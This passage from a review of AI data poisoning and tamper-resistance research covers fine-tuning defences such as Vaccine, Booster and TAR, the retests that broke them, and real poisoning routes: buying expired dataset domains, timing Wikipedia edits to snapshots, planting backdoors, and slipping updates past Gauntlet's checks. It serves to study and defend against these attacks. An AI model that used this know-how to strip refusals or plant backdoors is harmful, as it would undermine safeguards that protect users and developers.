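Here $x_i$ is a harmful request, $y_i$ is a safe answer, and $\delta_l$ is the perturbation added to layer $l$. A first pass through the model computes $g_l$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's activations. For example, if a model has two layers with gradients of length 3 and 4, and $r$ is 1, the perturbations have lengths 0.6 and 0.8. A second pass computes the loss with the perturbations in place, and the trainer updates the parameters to lower that loss. Safety training takes twice as long, but the developer does it only once for all customers.

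The experiments used Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters, and the smaller OPT. When 5% of a customer's 1,000 examples were harmful, Vaccine reduced the share of harmful answers from Llama 2 from 52.6% to 42.8%. When 20% were harmful, the share fell only from 60.0% to 56.6%. Average accuracy on the customer's task fell from 94.4% to 93.4%. Random perturbations worked much less well than those computed from gradients. In one comparison, they left more harmful answers and lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

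The models in these tests weren't very safe even without an attack. After fine-tuning with no harmful data, the model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 48.6% of requests and the Vaccine model to 42.4%, so much of Vaccine's advantage was there without an attack. Compared with these baselines, making 5% of the data harmful added 4.0 points with ordinary safety training and only 0.4 with Vaccine, but making 20% harmful added 11.4 points with ordinary safety training and 14.2 with Vaccine. Vaccine seems to help against small amounts of harmful data but lose this benefit as the amount grows.

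### One Booster update

Booster also uses harmful answers during safety training, so that the trainer can simulate the attack. Let $f$ be the loss on safe answers to harmful requests and $h$ the loss on harmful answers. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; f(\theta) + \lambda\left[h(\theta) - h\!\left(\theta - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla h(\theta)\rVert}\right)\right].$$

The expression in square brackets is how much the harmful loss would fall if an attacker took one step of length $\alpha$. Booster is designed to make harmful training slow to take effect, not to make the harmful loss high, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight this goal gets.

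Each update needs three gradients. The trainer computes the gradient of $f$ on a batch of safe answers, then the gradient of $h$ on a batch of harmful ones. The third is the gradient of $h$ again on the same harmful batch, but at the parameters the simulated step would reach. The update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left[\nabla f(\theta_t) + \lambda\bigl(\nabla h(\theta_t) - \nabla h(\theta_t')\bigr)\right],$$

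where $\theta_t'$ stands for the parameters after the simulated step. The trainer then discards $\theta_t'$. An exact gradient would also have to include how the simulated step itself changes with $\theta$, which requires second derivatives, so Booster leaves that part out to save computation.

Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta = 1$, with $f = \tfrac12\theta^2$ and $h = \tfrac12(\theta - 4)^2$. Safe training moves the parameter towards 0, and harmful training moves it towards 4. The gradient of $f$ is 1 and that of $h$ is $-3$. With $\alpha = 1$, the simulated step moves the parameter to 2, where the gradient of $h$ is $-2$ and the harmful loss has fallen from 4.5 to 2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the full gradient is $1 + 0.5 \times (-3 + 2) = 0.5$. A learning rate of 0.1 then moves the parameter to 0.95, whereas safe training alone would move it to 0.9.

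In this example, the penalty keeps the parameter closer to the harmful target, because the harmful loss is flatter there and falls less in one step. A network with billions of parameters has other ways to flatten the loss, but Huang and colleagues observed something similar. The Booster model started fine-tuning with a lower harmful loss than the ordinary safety-trained model. Its loss then fell slowly, and after 2,000 steps it was higher than the ordinary model's.

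### How much harmful data Booster withstood

The table shows how often Llama 2 gave a harmful answer after fine-tuning on a customer's 1,000 examples. All the figures come from the *Booster* experiments, which used different safety data from the *Vaccine* experiments, so the two papers' figures aren't comparable.

| Harmful share of the customer's data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
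|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 21.9% | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 15% | 49.3% | 44.1% | 14.2% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 55.2% | 25.5% |

Average accuracy on the customer's task was 93.0% with Booster and 90.4% with ordinary safety training. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Booster cut harmful answers from 64.3% to 11.2% on Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and from 25.5% to 1.6% on Qwen2 (7 billion). Safety training took about three times as long with Booster.

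The defence failed when the customer supplied more data. With 2,500 examples, 250 of them harmful, the Booster model gave harmful answers to 50.9% of requests. Booster also helped little when the customer was training the model to answer general requests, where the rate was 36.7%, compared with 40.7% for ordinary safety training. Training in that case went through the data 100 times instead of 20, which may have weakened the defence.

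The method is also sensitive to its settings. Fifty harmful examples were enough to simulate the attack, but 20 were not. When Huang and colleagues raised the length of the simulated step from 0.1 to 0.5, the rate of harmful answers jumped from 8.3% to 72.4%, far worse than with no simulated step. The harmful examples used in safety training also came from the same source as the attacker's, which a real provider couldn't count on.

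Lisa, a different defence, alternates between the customer's data and safety data during the customer's fine-tuning. In tests on mathematics problems, combining it with Booster reduced harmful answers to about 2%, but accuracy fell from about 18% with Booster alone to 14%. The combination requires extra computation for every customer and works only if the provider runs the fine-tuning, so it can't protect open weights.

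### Simulating a longer attack

Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, for models whose weights anyone can download. Booster simulates one step of harmful training, but TAR simulates attacks of 64 steps:

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\bigl[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\bigr] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $a(\theta)$ stands for the parameters after a simulated attack $a$. The loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the safeguard still works after the attack, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the model keeps its ordinary abilities.

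For each update, the trainer simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on dangerous material, computes the gradient of $L_{\text{TR}}$ at several points along the way, and applies these gradients to the parameters from before the attack. If an attack moves a parameter from 0 to 2 and the gradient at 2 is 5, the trainer subtracts $5\eta$ from 0. This treats the attack as a fixed shift in the parameters and avoids differentiating through the attack's 64 steps.

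When Tamirisa and colleagues set $L_{\text{TR}}$ to the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed, the attacker's loss exploded in the first few steps but stayed low in later ones. Huang and colleagues tried a similar term, and their model collapsed into repeating a single word. To protect against the recovery of dangerous knowledge, TAR instead rewards the model for spreading its predictions evenly over all tokens after the attack, which keeps the attacker's loss high for longer.

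In the main experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 a safeguard against answering multiple-choice questions related to weapons and cyberattacks, on which random guessing scores 25%. They then tried 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject, most with 500 steps, and averaged the results.

| Subject | Score without a safeguard | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Best other method after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
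|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR did much better than the other methods, but it reduced general knowledge by an average of 10.6 points. Averaging over attacks also makes any defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker can try many attacks and keep the one that works.

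TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, according to the paper's table (the text gives 61.7%), compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten.

### Repeating the attacks

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested TAR and RepNoise, an older method that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise. It used the models that the methods' developers had released, and didn't test Vaccine or Booster.

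They first repeated the developers' own attacks but shuffled the training examples differently in each of five runs. At two of the learning rates tested, the most damaging run against RepNoise produced about as many harmful answers as an attack on the undefended model. The biology version of TAR had reportedly held its score at chance under two attacks and at about 45% under a third. In the new runs, each of the three attacks raised the score above 60% at least once. Someone with the weights can repeat an attack as often as they like, and an attack that works one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

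Changing the fine-tuning software made attacks on both methods more reliable, and small changes to the training settings did the same for attacks on TAR. Qi and colleagues traced part of TAR's apparent strength to very large gradients at the start of an attack, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Attack settings that avoided this instability recovered the knowledge more consistently.

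Even without fine-tuning, the first released version of TAR's score on the biology questions rose from about 25% to more than 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. The second version didn't have this weakness, but it often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

A broader set of tests showed more damage to ordinary abilities. The second version scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model, and its score on a programming test fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It also complied with more harmful requests (18.8% on one test, up from 4.3%), perhaps because the new training had weakened the model's original refusals.

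### The developers' replies

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted several of these findings in a later version of their paper. The data meant to preserve ordinary abilities had contained a lot of the material that TAR was supposed to suppress. Removing that material and retraining the models fixed the weakness to the chat format. They also found that a software bug had overridden their random seeds, so their tests used example orders that had already occurred in TAR's training. After they fixed the bug, results at 1,000 steps varied from run to run, but they report that the protection was consistent for 500 steps under nearly all attacks. They now claim resistance to hundreds of steps, whereas according to Qi and colleagues they had originally claimed as many as 5,000.

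*Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced the RepNoise defence, had described a similar problem. An appendix reports that the defence survived three passes through the attacker's data with one random seed but failed after one pass with another, at the same learning rate. The paper calls this sensitivity a limitation.

In *Booster*, Huang and colleagues describe the failures of TAR and RepNoise as "corner attack cases" and argue that research on such defences should continue. This argument is weak for open weights, since an attacker can look for corner cases. It is more reasonable for a fine-tuning service, where the provider chooses the software, the settings and the order of the examples. But customers still choose the data, and the *Booster* results show that adding more harmful examples can be enough to defeat a defence.

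Qi and colleagues suggest that these defences may still be useful. They compare them to safes, some of which are rated to resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly claim protection against specified kinds of fine-tuning for a stated number of steps, and even a weak safeguard might stop customers from removing refusals by accident.

Later work suggests that defenses often do worse in independent tests than their developers claim. *TamperBench* (2026) cites a finding that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while tests by other researchers show that the best methods withstand only several hundred. It tests 21 open-weight models with a shared set of nine attacks, so that results don't depend on each team's choice of attacks.

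### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of pre-training

Resistance to fine-tuning may matter little if there are easier ways to misuse a model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning to raise the attack success rate against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. They point out that pre-trained models already contain much harmful knowledge, so an attacker may only have to bring it out. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than retraining requires.

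A developer can avoid this problem by removing documents on a dangerous subject before pre-training, so that the model never learns the subject and prompts can't elicit knowledge of it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents such filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. An attacker would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model, which should take far more data than the 100 examples that weakened Llama 2's refusals.

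However, filtering addresses a narrower problem than Vaccine and Booster. A model needs no specialist documents to write threats or insults, so a customer could still fine-tune a filtered model to produce them. An attacker who already has the filtered-out documents could also put them in the prompt. If the filter is too broad, the model doesn't learn harmless knowledge from the same field. A developer has to filter before pre-training begins, while Vaccine, Booster and TAR can start from an existing model.

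## What has been observed outside experiments

In the experiments described so far, researchers added the poisoned data or false gradients themselves, but an outside attacker first has to get them into the training process. Researchers have measured how easy that is, artists and protesters have tried it, and one company has accused an intern of interfering with its training. There is much less evidence that anyone has damaged a released generator.

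### Buying part of a dataset

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. A developer may download the images years after the list was compiled, and by then some of the domain names have expired. Anyone can buy an expired domain name and put different images at the old addresses.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could control by buying expired domains. They looked up every domain from two locations in May 2022 and again in August, and counted it as expired only if all four lookups failed. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures. The table shows what a larger budget could buy.

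| Dataset and year of release | Pictures listed | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 1.19% | At least 0.12% |
| CC3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
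| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% |

The paper's text gives a slightly different range for the same budget, 0.02% to 0.79%, so these figures are approximate. Older lists tend to have more expired domains, but new lists can have them too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought 0.1% of it for less than $1,000, because domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting the addresses.

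Buying an expired domain affects only people who download the pictures afterwards. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the pictures they controlled in that dataset and at least half of its requests to their domains were for pictures on the dataset's list. More than 800 downloads met both conditions. They answered every request with an error message, so they didn't poison anyone's data.

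The attacker can change the pictures but not the captions, which are part of the list. This hardly matters to an attacker who wants a model to mislabel one chosen picture, because they can pick domains whose captions already suit the attack. In one simulation, replacing 1,000 pictures made a safety filter built for Stable Diffusion classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

Fixed captions are a bigger obstacle to an attack like Nightshade, which needs many pictures of one concept. When Shan and colleagues trained a generator from scratch, the attack needed poisoned pictures equal to about 2% of the clean ones related to the concept. Expired domains hold 0.71% of LAION-400M. If pictures of dogs are as common there as elsewhere in the dataset, an attacker who bought all those domains would still fall short of 2%. This comparison is rough because the 2% figure comes from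 one small training run, but it suggests that expired domains are more useful for planting narrow errors than for spoiling a common concept. A trainer who updates an existing model with a small part of the dataset could be more exposed if that part includes many of the attacker's pictures.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used this method by searching for domains that had changed owner and now served different pictures. In CC3M they found one, which belonged to a domain reseller and returned advertisements. In LAION-400M, where about 180 million pictures had changed, they checked a few thousand domains and found nothing that looked malicious.

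The CC3M search is stronger evidence than the LAION-400M search because the researchers had the original files and could detect any change, although they checked only domains with more than ten pictures. For LAION-400M, they had only a numerical summary of each original picture, made by a CLIP model. A small adversarial perturbation could leave that summary almost unchanged, so the search might have missed it.

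### Editing Wikipedia before it is copied

Text datasets often include Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on copies that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. A false statement in one of these copies stays there even if a volunteer removes it from the website minutes later.

At the time of the study, Wikipedia copied its articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues used earlier copies to predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They combined these predictions with 18 months of records showing how fast volunteers undo edits. About a third of the corrections had taken more than an hour. They estimated that well-timed edits could have put false text into the copies of 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest was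 25.3%. These figures were higher partly because smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

These calculations use past records because the researchers considered it unethical to make false edits themselves. An attacker who tried to edit hundreds of thousands of articles within a day would run into rate limits and account blocks. A few hundred edits would be much less conspicuous and could be enough for a narrow goal.

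### What the keepers of datasets changed

The maintainer of a dataset can protect a list of web addresses by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered in any way. The trainer recomputes the hash after downloading and discards every image that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of the ten datasets, six of the datasets began to include hashes, among them LAION-400M and CC3M. The researchers also added an option to check the hashes to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

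The check stops the attack but also discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original files. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded the rest. Requiring an exact match therefore excludes more than 60% of the available pictures, which is a strong reason to leave the check off. A looser code that tolerates small changes would keep most of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to produce the same code as the original.

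A hash shows only that a picture hasn't changed since the dataset's maintainer computed the hash. If an artist had perturbed the picture with Nightshade before then, the hash would match the perturbed version and the picture would pass the check. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper, including the picture list for Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order over a full day. They estimated that vandalism takes 2.5 hours on average to detect, so an edit made at a random moment would stay out of the copy about 90% of the time. They also suggested holding each copy back for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. According to their records, this would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia,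 acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

Neither kind of protection works for general web crawls such as Common Crawl. Web pages constantly change for legitimate reasons, and they have no trusted original for comparison and no editor to review them. A trainer could accept a picture and caption only if they appear together on many websites, but an attacker could set up more websites.

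### Downloads of Glaze and Nightshade

Artists are the largest group known to have put perturbed pictures online on purpose. Nightshade drew so many users in its first days, in January 2024, that its developers had to add download sites, VentureBeat reported. The University of Chicago reported 250,000 downloads in five days (*AI poisoning tool Nightshade received 250,000 downloads in 5 days*, 2024). Glaze, the older tool, had reached 2.2 million downloads by then, and the two tools' combined total has since passed 8.8 million, according to the LightShed project page.

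Download counts are a poor measure of how much perturbed art is in training data. One person may download several versions and never post a picture, while another may perturb a whole portfolio. Glaze's perturbations also work poorly as a poison, so downloads of that tool may have little bearing on the training of large generators.

Nightshade's developers write on their project page, which VentureBeat quotes, that they want to raise the cost of training on unlicensed data until licensing pictures becomes a viable alternative. They don't describe breaking models as their goal. The tool could partly achieve its purpose without visibly affecting any generator, because a company that spends money on detecting and discarding altered pictures already bears some of that cost.

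### Campaigns to feed crawlers false text

Protesters began to organise against text models in 2026. In January, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect corrupted training data. The Register, which first reported the story, cited an anonymous source who said the members work for major US AI companies. Nobody outside the project has confirmed who they are, and it is unclear from the reports how much of the material has reached a training set.

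A second campaign uses discussion forums. In *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the trade publication AdNews describes a Reddit group for data poisoning that started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. Members post invented stories written as personal experiences, because AI companies value that kind of text. Similar misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

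That incident shows that false posts can reach users, but it is weak evidence of data poisoning. A search engine can retrieve pages and have an already trained model summarize them. If the pages are false, the summary can be false too, even though nobody has changed the model's parameters. Removing the pages would fix that error at once, whereas an error learned in training would remain in the model and could appear without any search.

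Such campaigns also have a harder task than the attackers in the experiments. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents that all taught the same response to one trigger. Protesters who want to make a model generally unreliable have to outweigh the accurate text on every subject they choose. If thousands of people each invent a different story, their posts also train the model toward different claims. A group that repeated one false claim on an obscure subject would have a better chance.

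TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that companies also filter their data before training, which can remove some of the material. A plausible invented anecdote is harder to filter out than garbled text.

### The ByteDance case

The best-documented accusation of tampering inside a company concerns ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In October 2024, rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had sabotaged its model training. ByteDance then confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with training tasks (Fortune, 2024). The dismissal took place in August (Chen, South China Morning Post).

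ByteDance rejected rumours of millions of dollars in losses involving thousands of graphics processors, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*. It also said the interference had affected a research project in its commercial technology team but no official project or other business.

In November 2024 ByteDance sued the former intern in Beijing. TechNode (2024), citing the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, reports that the company demanded 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), another 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. It accused him of altering code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated its resources. The company declined to comment on the lawsuit, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024). These reports date from the start of the case,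 before any court had tested the claims about what he did or why.

If the accusation is true, the intern changed the training code itself, so code review and limits on who can change the code are more relevant here than robust aggregation or a filter for training data. The company took the insider threat seriously enough to sue, but the case isn't evidence that a released generator was harmed.

### Training runs that accept strangers' machines

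A stranger can send false updates only to a training run that accepts strangers, and the best-known early public runs did not. INTELLECT-1 trained a 10-billion-parameter model over the internet in 2024, using up to 14 groups of machines whose owners the organisers had approved. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes the training of a 1.2-billion-parameter model as the first pre-training run that anyone could join without approval or identification.

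Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, then trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens in the same open way. At least 70 participants contributed over the course of the run. Each trained a complete copy of the model for 30 steps at a time, then submitted the change in its parameters. Gauntlet, a system of checks introduced in the smaller run, selected which participants' changes to use.

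In Gauntlet, a computer called a validator tests the submissions. It applies a participant's change to the model and measures how much the loss falls on a small sample of text. Testing everyone in every round would take too long, so the validator tests a few participants each time and keeps a running ranking. It also runs quick checks on all of them, such as whether they are still working from the current version of the model.

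Participants earn rewards for useful work, which gives them a reason to copy someone else's. The validator therefore compares how much a submission lowers the loss on the text assigned to that participant and on other text. Honest training should lower it more on the assigned text, for example by 0.02 compared with 0.01 on other text. If the loss falls more on the other text, the participant probably didn't train on the assigned text and gets a negative score.

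Finally, the system rescales each submission based on how its length compares with the median. If most have a length of about 1 and one has a length of 100, the long one can't dominate the average. This counters the attack in which Bagdasaryan and colleagues replaced a whole model in one round by multiplying their update.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted changes per round, and the system used 16.9 of them. The difference doesn't measure the number of attackers, because the system accepted at most 20 submissions per round and deliberately kept some participants in reserve. According to Lidin and colleagues, it also left out submissions that failed a check, were of poor quality or seemed to be copies. A slow connection or a faulty machine could account for some of these.

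The finished model scored 67.1% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which Meta trained in its own data centres on almost twice as many tokens. Clearly nobody wrecked the run, but the scores can't rule out a backdoor, and neither can Gauntlet's main check. An attacker could train honestly on the assigned text and add a few examples with a trigger, and the submission would still lower the loss on ordinary text and have a normal length. In the experiments with *Neurotoxin*, attackers planted lasting backdoors even though the server limited the length of every update.

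Joining this run also required at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which few casual saboteurs have. Newer systems aim to remove that barrier. *Agora* (2026) describes open training on consumer graphics cards, with different machines holding different layers, and reports that the loss stayed close to that of a conventional run even when machines failed. False activations are harder to handle than failures, because the other machines can tell when an answer is missing, but a false activation arrives on time and looks like any other. SENTINEL, the system of verifiers described earlier, was built to deal with false activations.

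### The duty in Article 15(5)

Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or the pre-trained components used in training. It applies only to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring.

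A text or image generator doesn't count as high-risk just because it is powerful or widely used. A company that builds a high-risk hiring tool on another company's language model would have to consider whether someone had poisoned that model, although it may not have access to the training data. The article doesn't require anyone to publish the results of such checks, so the public might not learn of an attack even if a company found one.

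### What a lack of reported cases can show

The more likely an attack is to be detected, the more reassuring it is that none has been reported. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a model is initially thought as likely to be poisoned as clean. If the attack would have made the whole model useless, and ordinary tests would reveal this 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability of poisoning from 50% to about 5%. If the attack planted a backdoor that the same tests would reveal only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 47%. Normal test scores are therefore good evidence against the first kind of attack but poor evidence against the second.

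Outsiders can rarely do better than such tests. Carlini and colleagues could search CC3M for replaced pictures because the list is public and they had the original files. Developers of commercial generators seldom publish their training data, so nobody else can search it in the same way. A developer that finds poisoned documents may prefer to remove them quietly, because an announcement could worry customers and reveal to the attacker how the documents were detected.

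Tampering can remain undisclosed for some time after a company notices it. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but confirmed this only in October, after rumours had spread, so a count of publicly known cases in September would have missed it.
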